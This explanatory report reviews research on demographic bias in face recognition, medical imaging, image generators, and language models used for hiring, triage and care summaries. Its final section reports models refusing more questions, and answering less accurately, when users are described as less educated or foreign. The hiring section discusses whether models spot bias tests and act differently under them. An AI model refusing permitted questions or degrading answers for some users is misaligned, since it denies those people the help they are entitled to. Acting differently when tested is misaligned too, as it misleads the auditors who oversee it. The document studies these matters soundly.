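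Grother reports that most one-to-one algorithms submitted since 2019 still show these gaps. In one of his examples, an algorithm from the company Innovatrics compared men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold. It falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. When one man was from Poland and the other from Ghana, it falsely matched at most about 1 in a million pairs. So most false matches are between people from the same part of the world.

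NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which algorithms searched a database of about 728,000 border photographs for matches to 858,000 other photographs. NIST lacks detailed records of ethnicity, so it groups people by sex and region of birth. The false positive rate here is the share of searches for people outside the database that wrongly return someone. One algorithm's rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and 19 times higher for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

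These ratios partly reflect the makeup of the database, which had more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women. A rough adjustment for these numbers, assuming that women match mainly with women from their own region, brings the two ratios much closer, to about 60 and 50. The 19-fold figure therefore probably understates how poorly that algorithm told West African women apart.

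Defenders of the technology say that the best algorithms now show small gaps between groups, and NIST's results support this. But people benefit only if their police force, airport or shop uses one of those algorithms at a suitable threshold.

### UK police searches

British police use software from Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, roughly 25,000 times a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports an unusually detailed public test of this software. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies, who described their own ethnicity. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, black and white people and between men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people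 who were not.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The groups differed once the laboratory applied a threshold:

| Group | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | Correct matches found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
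| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 5.5% for black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Nearly all the black people affected were women, so looking only at race would have hidden most of the problem. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives in any group, but the software missed 13% of the black people it should have found, compared with 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

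News reports said that the software wrongly matched black women almost 100 times as often as white women. That ratio is very uncertain because the rate for white women is based on very few errors. The ten-point gap is more reliable, but the test included only 60 black women, so the true rate for black women could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, unlike much CCTV footage.

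A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, and who that is depends partly on whom the police search for. When the laboratory reweighted its searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales, black women's share of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.7 fell from 37% to 9%, and white men's rose from 4% to 29%. Black women were still heavily overrepresented among the false matches, since they account for only about 1% of those arrests, while white men account for 69%.

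Documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, more than a year before the results came out. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. That figure doesn't separate the correct matches the police lost from the false ones they avoided, so it doesn't show whether raising the threshold was worthwhile.

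The police and the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police were using. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that searches at the police's setting succeed over 99% of the time when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's figures, that success rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps are large. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

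The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and says it can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. The old software met the same standard for false positives at a threshold of 0.85, so the variation depends on the setting as well as the software. Police may also have been using an outdated product, as its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

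Police have not yet adopted the new algorithm nationally. In November 2026, the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could have it from 2027. It also promised laws requiring independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek court orders to stop a force using the technology.

A week later, police inspectors reported that the current software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, the inspectors also found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence. This finding weakens the Home Office's defence, because it had relied on manual checks to protect the public from the software's bias.

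Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken face recognition matches by March 2026. Robert Williams in Michigan, Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Porcha Woodruff, all of whom are black, were arrested after false matches. Police held Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

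Nine cases are too few to estimate how often this happens or how much more often it happens to black people. Police don't routinely publish how many searches they run or how many lead to mistaken arrests, and some people may never learn that a search led officers to them. In Britain, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. But live cameras in London misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, who says police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

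Human review is a limited safeguard. Many investigators use no threshold, so the program always returns a list of candidates. If the suspect isn't in the database, everyone on the list is someone else, chosen for looking like the suspect. Grother notes that people are much worse than current algorithms at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, hurried, or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. An officer can do better by checking other evidence, such as whether the suspect was pregnant.

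Private companies have also misidentified people with face recognition. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used it to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly black and Asian communities, and in 2023 they banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

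### Chest X-rays

In medical imaging the most worrying error is often a missed diagnosis. In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on three large US collections of chest X-rays, containing more than 700,000 images. They measured how often a model labelled a patient as healthy when the records showed disease. This happened more often to women, black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The error was often even more common for patients in two of these groups, such as black women.

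Critics replied in 2022 that no one could tell from the data why error rates differed between groups. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and it may have made more mistakes for some groups than for others. Disease was also more common in some groups, which alone can make error rates differ. Whatever the cause, patients are harmed when they are sent home with an untreated disease.

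Newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, so developers don't need to label each disease by hand. In 2025 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested such vision-language models on five collections of chest X-rays from around the world. Compared with board-certified radiologists, the models more consistently missed disease in disadvantaged groups, and black women had some of the highest rates of missed disease. The comparison with radiologists makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to some patients' X-rays being more difficult to read. The models' internal representations also contained a good deal of information about patients' demographics, although developers hadn't explicitly trained the models to identify them.

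### Pedestrian detection

Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images after labelling the apparent age, sex and skin tone of the people in them. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The first version of the study, in 2023, also reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people about 7.5 points more often than lighter-skinned people. The later version emphasises the age gap and a gap between men and women at night.

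Children are smaller than adults and fill fewer pixels, which may explain part of the difference. The test used research models working from single images, whereas a commercial vehicle records a pedestrian in many successive frames and may have radar or laser sensors. A 20-point gap in this test therefore does not imply an equal gap in collisions. The gap is still a good reason for manufacturers to publish separate results for children.

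### Stereotypes in generated images and video

A request for a picture of a judge has no single correct answer, so researchers compare many generated pictures with a standard, such as the real makeup of the occupation. In 2023 Bloomberg journalists generated 5,100 images with Stable Diffusion, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three terms related to crime. About 3% of the judges appeared to be women, compared with 34% of real US judges. About 70% of the fast-food workers had darker skin, although 70% of real US fast-food workers were white. The model therefore exaggerated differences between occupations as well as reproducing them.

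In 2025, journalists at WIRED found similar patterns in OpenAI's video generator, Sora. It depicted pilots, chief executives and professors as men, and flight attendants, receptionists and childcare workers as women. When asked for a disabled person, it showed someone in a wheelchair.

Whether an image generator should match the current workforce or show equal numbers of men and women is a value judgement, like the choice between fairness measures. Showing 3% of judges as women is hard to defend by either standard. Matching the workforce would be accurate, but it would also repeat the results of past discrimination. Crude corrections can fail too, as when Google's Gemini added racial diversity to historical scenes in 2024.

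### Consent and labels in test images

Many collections of test images were taken from the web without the consent of the people shown. Researchers then guess each person's sex or race from the picture, and their guesses may reflect the stereotypes they hope to measure. *Gender Shades* used official portraits, but its labels also came from people looking at the photographs. NIST used region of birth as a label, which is more objective but coarse.

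In November 2025 Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset designed to avoid these problems. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants gave informed consent, were paid, and can withdraw their images. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and annotators marked details such as lighting, pose and the outline of the body. These details let researchers check whether an apparent gap between groups comes from something else in the photographs. For instance, Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", and traced this partly to greater variety in their hairstyles.

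Asking for consent limits a dataset's size. FHIBE has about 24 people per country on average, too few to estimate an error rate for a group such as older women in one country. It is also far too small to measure false match rates of one in a million, which is why NIST still relies on government photographs of people who did not volunteer for testing.

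## Do language models discriminate when they screen job applicants?

People disagree about who deserves an interview, so screening decisions can't be checked against correct answers, as decisions about pairs of face photographs can. Researchers instead use a paired audit, in which they submit two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compare the decisions. If one group does better over many pairs, that signal must be the reason.

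### What paired audits found about employers

Economists used this method on human employers long before anyone tried it on language models. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with names such as Lakisha and Jamal, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024).

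The best human baseline comes from a much larger experiment that Kline, Rose and Walters reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received eight applications, in pairs with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

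The racial gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants over 40 heard back 0.6 percentage points less often than younger ones.

A name can also suggest a person's class or their parents' education. But Kline and colleagues found no significant differences between individual names within a group, so employers were probably responding mainly to race and sex.

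Paired audits detect disparate treatment but not disparate impact. An employer that penalised career breaks could pass a paired audit and still reject far more women than men.

### Conflicting audits, 2023 to 2025

The first audits of language models contradicted one another. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) sorted eight of them by result. Two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. Even studies of the same model, GPT-3.5, disagreed.

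A 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 by Huy Nghiem and colleagues found mixed results. The models preferred candidates with female names when choosing from a set, but proposed lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men when considering one candidate at a time. In a 2025 study of five models, Jiafu An and colleagues found higher scores for women but lower scores for Black men.

These audits used different models, names, prompts and tasks, so nobody could tell which difference caused the disagreement. Larger studies in 2026 held more of these factors constant.

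### A reversal between older and newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the design of the 2022 employer experiment to 14 language models. It used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model saw one candidate at a time, with instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

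The gap comes only from pairs in which the model advanced one candidate and not the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The same comparison for sex used 48,048 pairs per model.

In the table, positive numbers favour white names or men, and negative numbers favour Black names or women. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

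| Model | Race gap, in points | Sex gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | no result |
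| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Seven of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, even after a correction for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 newer models with results for sex favoured women, seven of them by less than a percentage point. The largest gap by either race or sex was in Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced roughly 28% of women and 22% of men.

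GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of white-named ones. Gao and colleagues describe this gap as larger than the human one, which they give as 1.6 points. The published figure for the human gap is 2.1 points, which is almost equal to the model's. The comparison is rough, because employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%.

The researchers suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back as methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this account, moving from +2.12 in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. Meta's two Llama models show a similar pattern, going from −3.01 in July 2024 to no clear gap four months later, although the later model is also much larger. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study (April 2026), had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The account also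 relies on a single model from 2023. The change of direction is well established for these models and this prompt, but its cause remains uncertain, partly because the researchers did not examine how any of the models were trained.

### Does the form of the question change the answer?

Lukk suspected that the earlier audits had different results because they tested different kinds of judgement. To test this, he wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe. Varying the names by race and sex gave him 600 distinct appeals. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals in order of priority, and divided $10,000 among several people.

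The direction of the bias depended on the task. When models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than white claimants, and Black and white claimants did not clearly differ. These effects are tiny, but an auditor who used only one task would have reported bias in only one direction.

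The contrast was sharper when models divided money. When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, most models gave everyone the same amount. When each person had a different story, which made the test less obvious, models almost never split the money equally in the comparisons by race. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, compared with an equal share of $2,500 for each of four people. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. Part of the increase may be noise, because he averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and random variation between the stories would also raise that average.

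The reason for a person's need mattered much more than their name. People whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it. Those who mentioned a stigmatised cause, such as heavy drinking, received a further $691 less, unless they said they were in recovery. Surveys show that the public judges welfare claimants similarly. It is unclear whether a charity or benefits office should want a model to copy this.

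Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: the openly available Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each field had 12 basic profiles, and each profile appeared under 40 names. The models rated profiles, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four.

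The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three fields and three kinds of judgement. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black-named applicants were 0.2 percentage points less likely than white-named applicants to make the shortlist, with a margin of error from 0.5 points less likely to 0.2 points more likely. Their ratings were 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half Lukk's figure.

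A null result is informative only if the test could have found an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It recovered a gap of half a standard deviation almost exactly and a gap of a quarter reasonably well, but could not distinguish gaps of a tenth or less from zero. They then collected more hiring rankings, which ruled out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the one Lukk had found for Asian claimants. A penalty of that size remains possible in the lending and triage rankings.

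They also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Both results were in the same direction as his, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may be specific to those appeals, or it may depend partly on whether a model can give equal ranks, as it could in the new study.

The study also weakens one explanation for Lukk's equal splits. He suggested that models may notice a test of racial bias and respond by treating everyone the same. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models gave equal ranks to every set of applications that differed only in race, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Equal ranks are correct for equal applications, so they don't reveal a hidden preference.

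The models usually identified the obvious tests, but their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When an open question asked what a request was for, they described 89% of the sets with identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of the disguised sets. When the question listed "a test of fairness" among the possible answers, they chose it for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of similar sets that contained no racial contrast.

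Vohra and Ravikiran also describe a mistake in their own work. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the weaker applications had accidentally been given Black names more often. Once each group had the same applications, the gap almost vanished.

### Why the two hiring audits differ

Gao and colleagues found significant gaps in most newer models, while a later study by Vohra and Ravikiran found none. Sample size explains part of the difference. Gao and colleagues tested each model on 24,024 pairs. In the hiring part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, each model made yes-or-no decisions on 120 applications with Black names and 120 with white names. A one-percentage-point gap in that sample would be about one extra acceptance, too few to distinguish from chance.

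The five models together made 600 decisions for each group, but all of them concerned the same 12 profiles. The reported margin of error seems narrow enough to rule out an average gap of one point in favour of Black applicants. A gap of 0.2 points is about one decision in 600, so changing the name hardly ever changed the answer. Qwen3.5-397B, the only model in both studies, gave different answers in 5.6% of Gao and colleagues' pairs, or about one in 18. If only that share of résumés is close enough to the borderline for a name to matter, a set of 12 may not contain any.

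The two studies also used different models and prompts. Many of Gao and colleagues' models were small, inexpensive versions, and their prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly used larger models and assigned no role. Both studies mainly ran models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, though employers may switch it on. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the small advantage for Black applicants in ratings almost disappeared.

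The two studies' results are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Neither study found a newer model that significantly favours white names over Black ones in hiring. Any preference is usually about one percentage point or less, and more often favours Black applicants. A study needs thousands of varied résumés to measure a gap that small.

### Order, wording and pay

The order in which a model reads applications can affect its rankings as much as the names on them. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four applicants, the one read first gained 0.11 of a position. That was about twice the largest effect of race or sex, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that order matters more.

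Roy, Majumdar and Deb found much larger order effects, in the opposite direction, in *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026). They tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. All four chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer could reduce this problem by running each comparison in both orders, at twice the cost.

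Roy and colleagues also compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection, with other surnames, and found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting. Some individual differences were large. One model scored the same résumé 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". But the researchers picked out these examples afterwards, and other examples showed the opposite pattern. The examples suggest unstable scoring more than caste bias, though an applicant who lost 23 points because of a surname would still have a fair complaint.

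Another November audit, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), tested salary estimates. It used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, most of them old by 2026, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the men's versions than for the women's.

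The men's and women's versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. The men's used terms such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and the women's used terms such as "empathetic" and "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the wording and the identity details separately. Male-typed wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, by 1.2% to 2.0%.

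This may help explain why audits of the same model disagree. GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men in Gao and colleagues' test, but Keita and colleagues found that it estimated higher salaries for the men's versions. The follow-up found no clear effect of the male name, title and pronouns on the model's estimates, so most of that gap probably came from the résumés' wording, which anonymising them would not remove.

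### Rejection by many employers at once

Most audits measure how one model treats a group on average, but an applicant's prospects also depend on whether different employers make the same mistakes. In the 2022 experiment, companies varied widely, so someone rejected unfairly by one company could often do better at another. If employers adopt similar language models, that person may face the same bias at all of them.

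Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten openly available models from different developers, each before and after post-training. They created vacancies in 76 occupations and asked each model to choose between two candidates, showing the candidates in each order half the time. To signal race, sex and age, they varied one candidate's name and graduation year. They counted a candidate as shut out if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

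The share of candidates shut out was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it. It would have been about 1% if each model had rejected candidates by coin toss, and about half if all ten had always agreed, because one of the two candidates in each comparison is rejected.

After post-training, the models gave more weight to whether a candidate's skills and experience suited the job, so they agreed more often about who was stronger. This, rather than bias, explains most of this increase. An employer would welcome the change, but a candidate who narrowly loses one such comparison is likely to lose the others too, even if a varied group of human recruiters would have been divided.

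Bias made some groups more likely to be shut out than others, with rates ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age. Age made the most difference. Candidates whose graduation dates implied an age of at least 45 were shut out 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for those 35 or under. Post-training lowered older candidates' chance of selection by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the chance fell in eight of the ten models. The changes for race and sex came largely from a few unusual models.

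Bone and colleagues had intermediate versions of only one model, Olmo 3, and traced most of its added age bias to the stage that trained it on example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in matching candidates to jobs, so skipping it would make the model worse at the task. Most audits cover only race and sex, and would miss the age bias.

The experiment probably overstates how often a real person would be shut out, because each candidate faced the same rival for the same vacancy ten times. Real applicants face different competition at each employer. But employers that buy the same product may agree even more closely than ten separate models do.

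### From a model to a hiring product

None of these audits tested a commercial hiring product in use, the kind of system at issue in the US lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*. Such a product combines a model with an employer's criteria, a prompt, software that extracts information from résumés, and a rule for choosing whom to interview based on the scores. Roy and colleagues argue that auditors should test this whole configuration and repeat the test whenever any part changes.

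The way an employer uses scores can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves whose averages differ by a twentieth of a standard deviation, about the size of the largest demographic effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. If an employer interviews the top half of applicants, members of the favoured group are about 4% more likely to get an interview. If it interviews only the top 1%, they are about 14% more likely.

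Scores also mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the score, out of 100, that best separated each model's own acceptances from its rejections. It was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer that replaced its model but kept the old cut-off could unintentionally change who gets interviews. Yes-or-no answers avoid this problem, but they can hide real differences between applicants. For a software job, one model shortlisted a candidate every time, even after the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé.

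Prompts in real use are also longer than those in most audits. According to Keita and colleagues, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that adding realistic detail to hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps. They are several times larger than most of the race gaps Gao and colleagues found with a short prompt, so a good result in a simple test is weak evidence that a product with a detailed prompt will be fair.

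Human recruiters may correct a model's recommendations or follow them. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. To find out what happens in practice, an auditor would need to submit paired applications to the live system, as Kline and colleagues did with employers, and track them to the recruiter's decision. The auditor would also need the employer's records of real applicants, because paired applications can't reveal disparate impact.

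## Do language models serve patients and users equally well?

Researchers also use paired audits to test the advice language models give to doctors, social workers and the public, usually by changing a label such as a patient's race, sex or income. Bias is harder to judge in medicine than in hiring, because a patient's group is sometimes a good reason for different care.

### Emergency patients with different labels

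In one of the largest medical audits, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, and presented each case with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models decided how urgent the case was, whether to order more tests, how intensively to treat the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the research team's own account, reports more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients with the same symptoms.

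The largest reported gap was in mental health. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended a mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models recommended urgent care and invasive procedures more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Extra care can harm patients, since an unnecessary invasive procedure exposes them to risk for no benefit.

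*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) ran 500 emergency cases through GPT-5 and found no improvement on the older GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Two 2026 studies tested products already in use, though with constructed cases. Every day, tens of thousands of US physicians consult OpenEvidence, which bases its answers on medical literature. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested it on 100 of these emergency cases with 20 different labels. Its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across groups, but it recommended mental health screening for 9% of patients with no label, 22% to 24% of those labelled transgender, 47% of those labelled Black transgender women, and 78% to 87% of those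 labelled homeless.

The other product was ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 of its answers to 60 cases written by clinicians. The product underestimated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. This difference was not significant, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them, so the study doesn't establish equal treatment. A bigger problem affected patients of every group. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. The 64 answers covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and in a further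 test the product recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes every time.

### When is different care medically justified?

A label justifies different care if it changes the chance of an illness, or the likely effect of a treatment, beyond what the rest of the patient's record shows. For example, severe abdominal pain is a reason to give a pregnancy test to any patient who could be pregnant, but not to other patients.

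Suppose a doctor orders a scan whenever the risk of a serious condition exceeds 2%. If the same symptoms imply a 3% risk at age 70 and a 1% risk at age 20, only the older patient gets a scan, even though the doctor applied the same threshold to both. Poorer people, however, tend to have worse health, so if income changes the risk at all, it is usually a reason to scan poorer patients more. A model that scans richer patients more often is in effect setting a higher threshold for poorer ones. It may have learned to do this from training text in which people who can pay get more scans, but that would not make it medically sound.

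Mental health screening is less clear-cut, because depression is more common in some of these groups and a clinician could reasonably ask about it more often. But advice that is the same in 100% of cases can't depend on what is wrong with the patient. According to UCSF's summary, the differences Omar's team found did not match what doctors would recommend.

Researchers can also leave out cases in which a difference might be justified. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) started from real emergency records at a Boston hospital and excluded pregnancies and other sex-linked conditions. It used the remaining records to create 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex and an invented first name. Five models rated each case on the five-level urgency scale that many hospitals use. Swapping the sex and name changed the rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.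 Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in 11.7% of pairs but in only about 0.4% of repeated runs of the same case, so random variation explains little of its result.

Many of these changes cancelled out, because some favoured men and others favoured women. But DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man, and for Gemini-3-Flash the ratio was 1.34. Two models were close to even, and Nemotron-3-Super, which changed its ratings most often, rated men as less urgent slightly more often. The medical evidence does not support treating women as less urgent. Young and Matthews cite research showing that women under 50 admitted to hospital with a heart attack died there more than twice as often as men of the same age.

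DeepSeek's ratings were also almost equally well calibrated against actual hospital admissions for men and women, so a hospital that checked only calibration would have approved the model with the strongest bias against women.

The direction of bias can vary even within one model. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients to another hospital more often but judged that women needed less pain medication.

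### Summaries of care records

A model can also affect care without recommending anything, by changing what a professional reads. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took a London council's real records of 617 older people and created a male and a female version of each. Two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, then summarised both versions.

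Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences by sex, but Gemma's described men's needs more directly than women's. Gemma used "complex", often about a person's medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only health complications. Gemma left out facts about women rather than inventing facts about men. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented diagnoses across all the models' summaries.

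English councils allocate care by need, so a social worker might give priority to a man described as having a complex history over a woman described as coping despite her limitations. Rickman measured wording, not decisions, so the effect on the care people receive is unknown. Llama 3 did the same job on the same records without a measurable gap between men and women, so a council could avoid this problem by testing models before choosing one.

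### Education, country and language

Answer quality can also depend on who is asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested three models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the researchers put a short invented biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. All three models answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little formal education or limited English, and least accurately when it described someone with both. Among users described as coming from outside the United States, those who were highly educated fared much better.

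Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers suggest that post-training on human ratings may encourage worse answers to less educated users. These models are now old, and few real users begin by describing their education.

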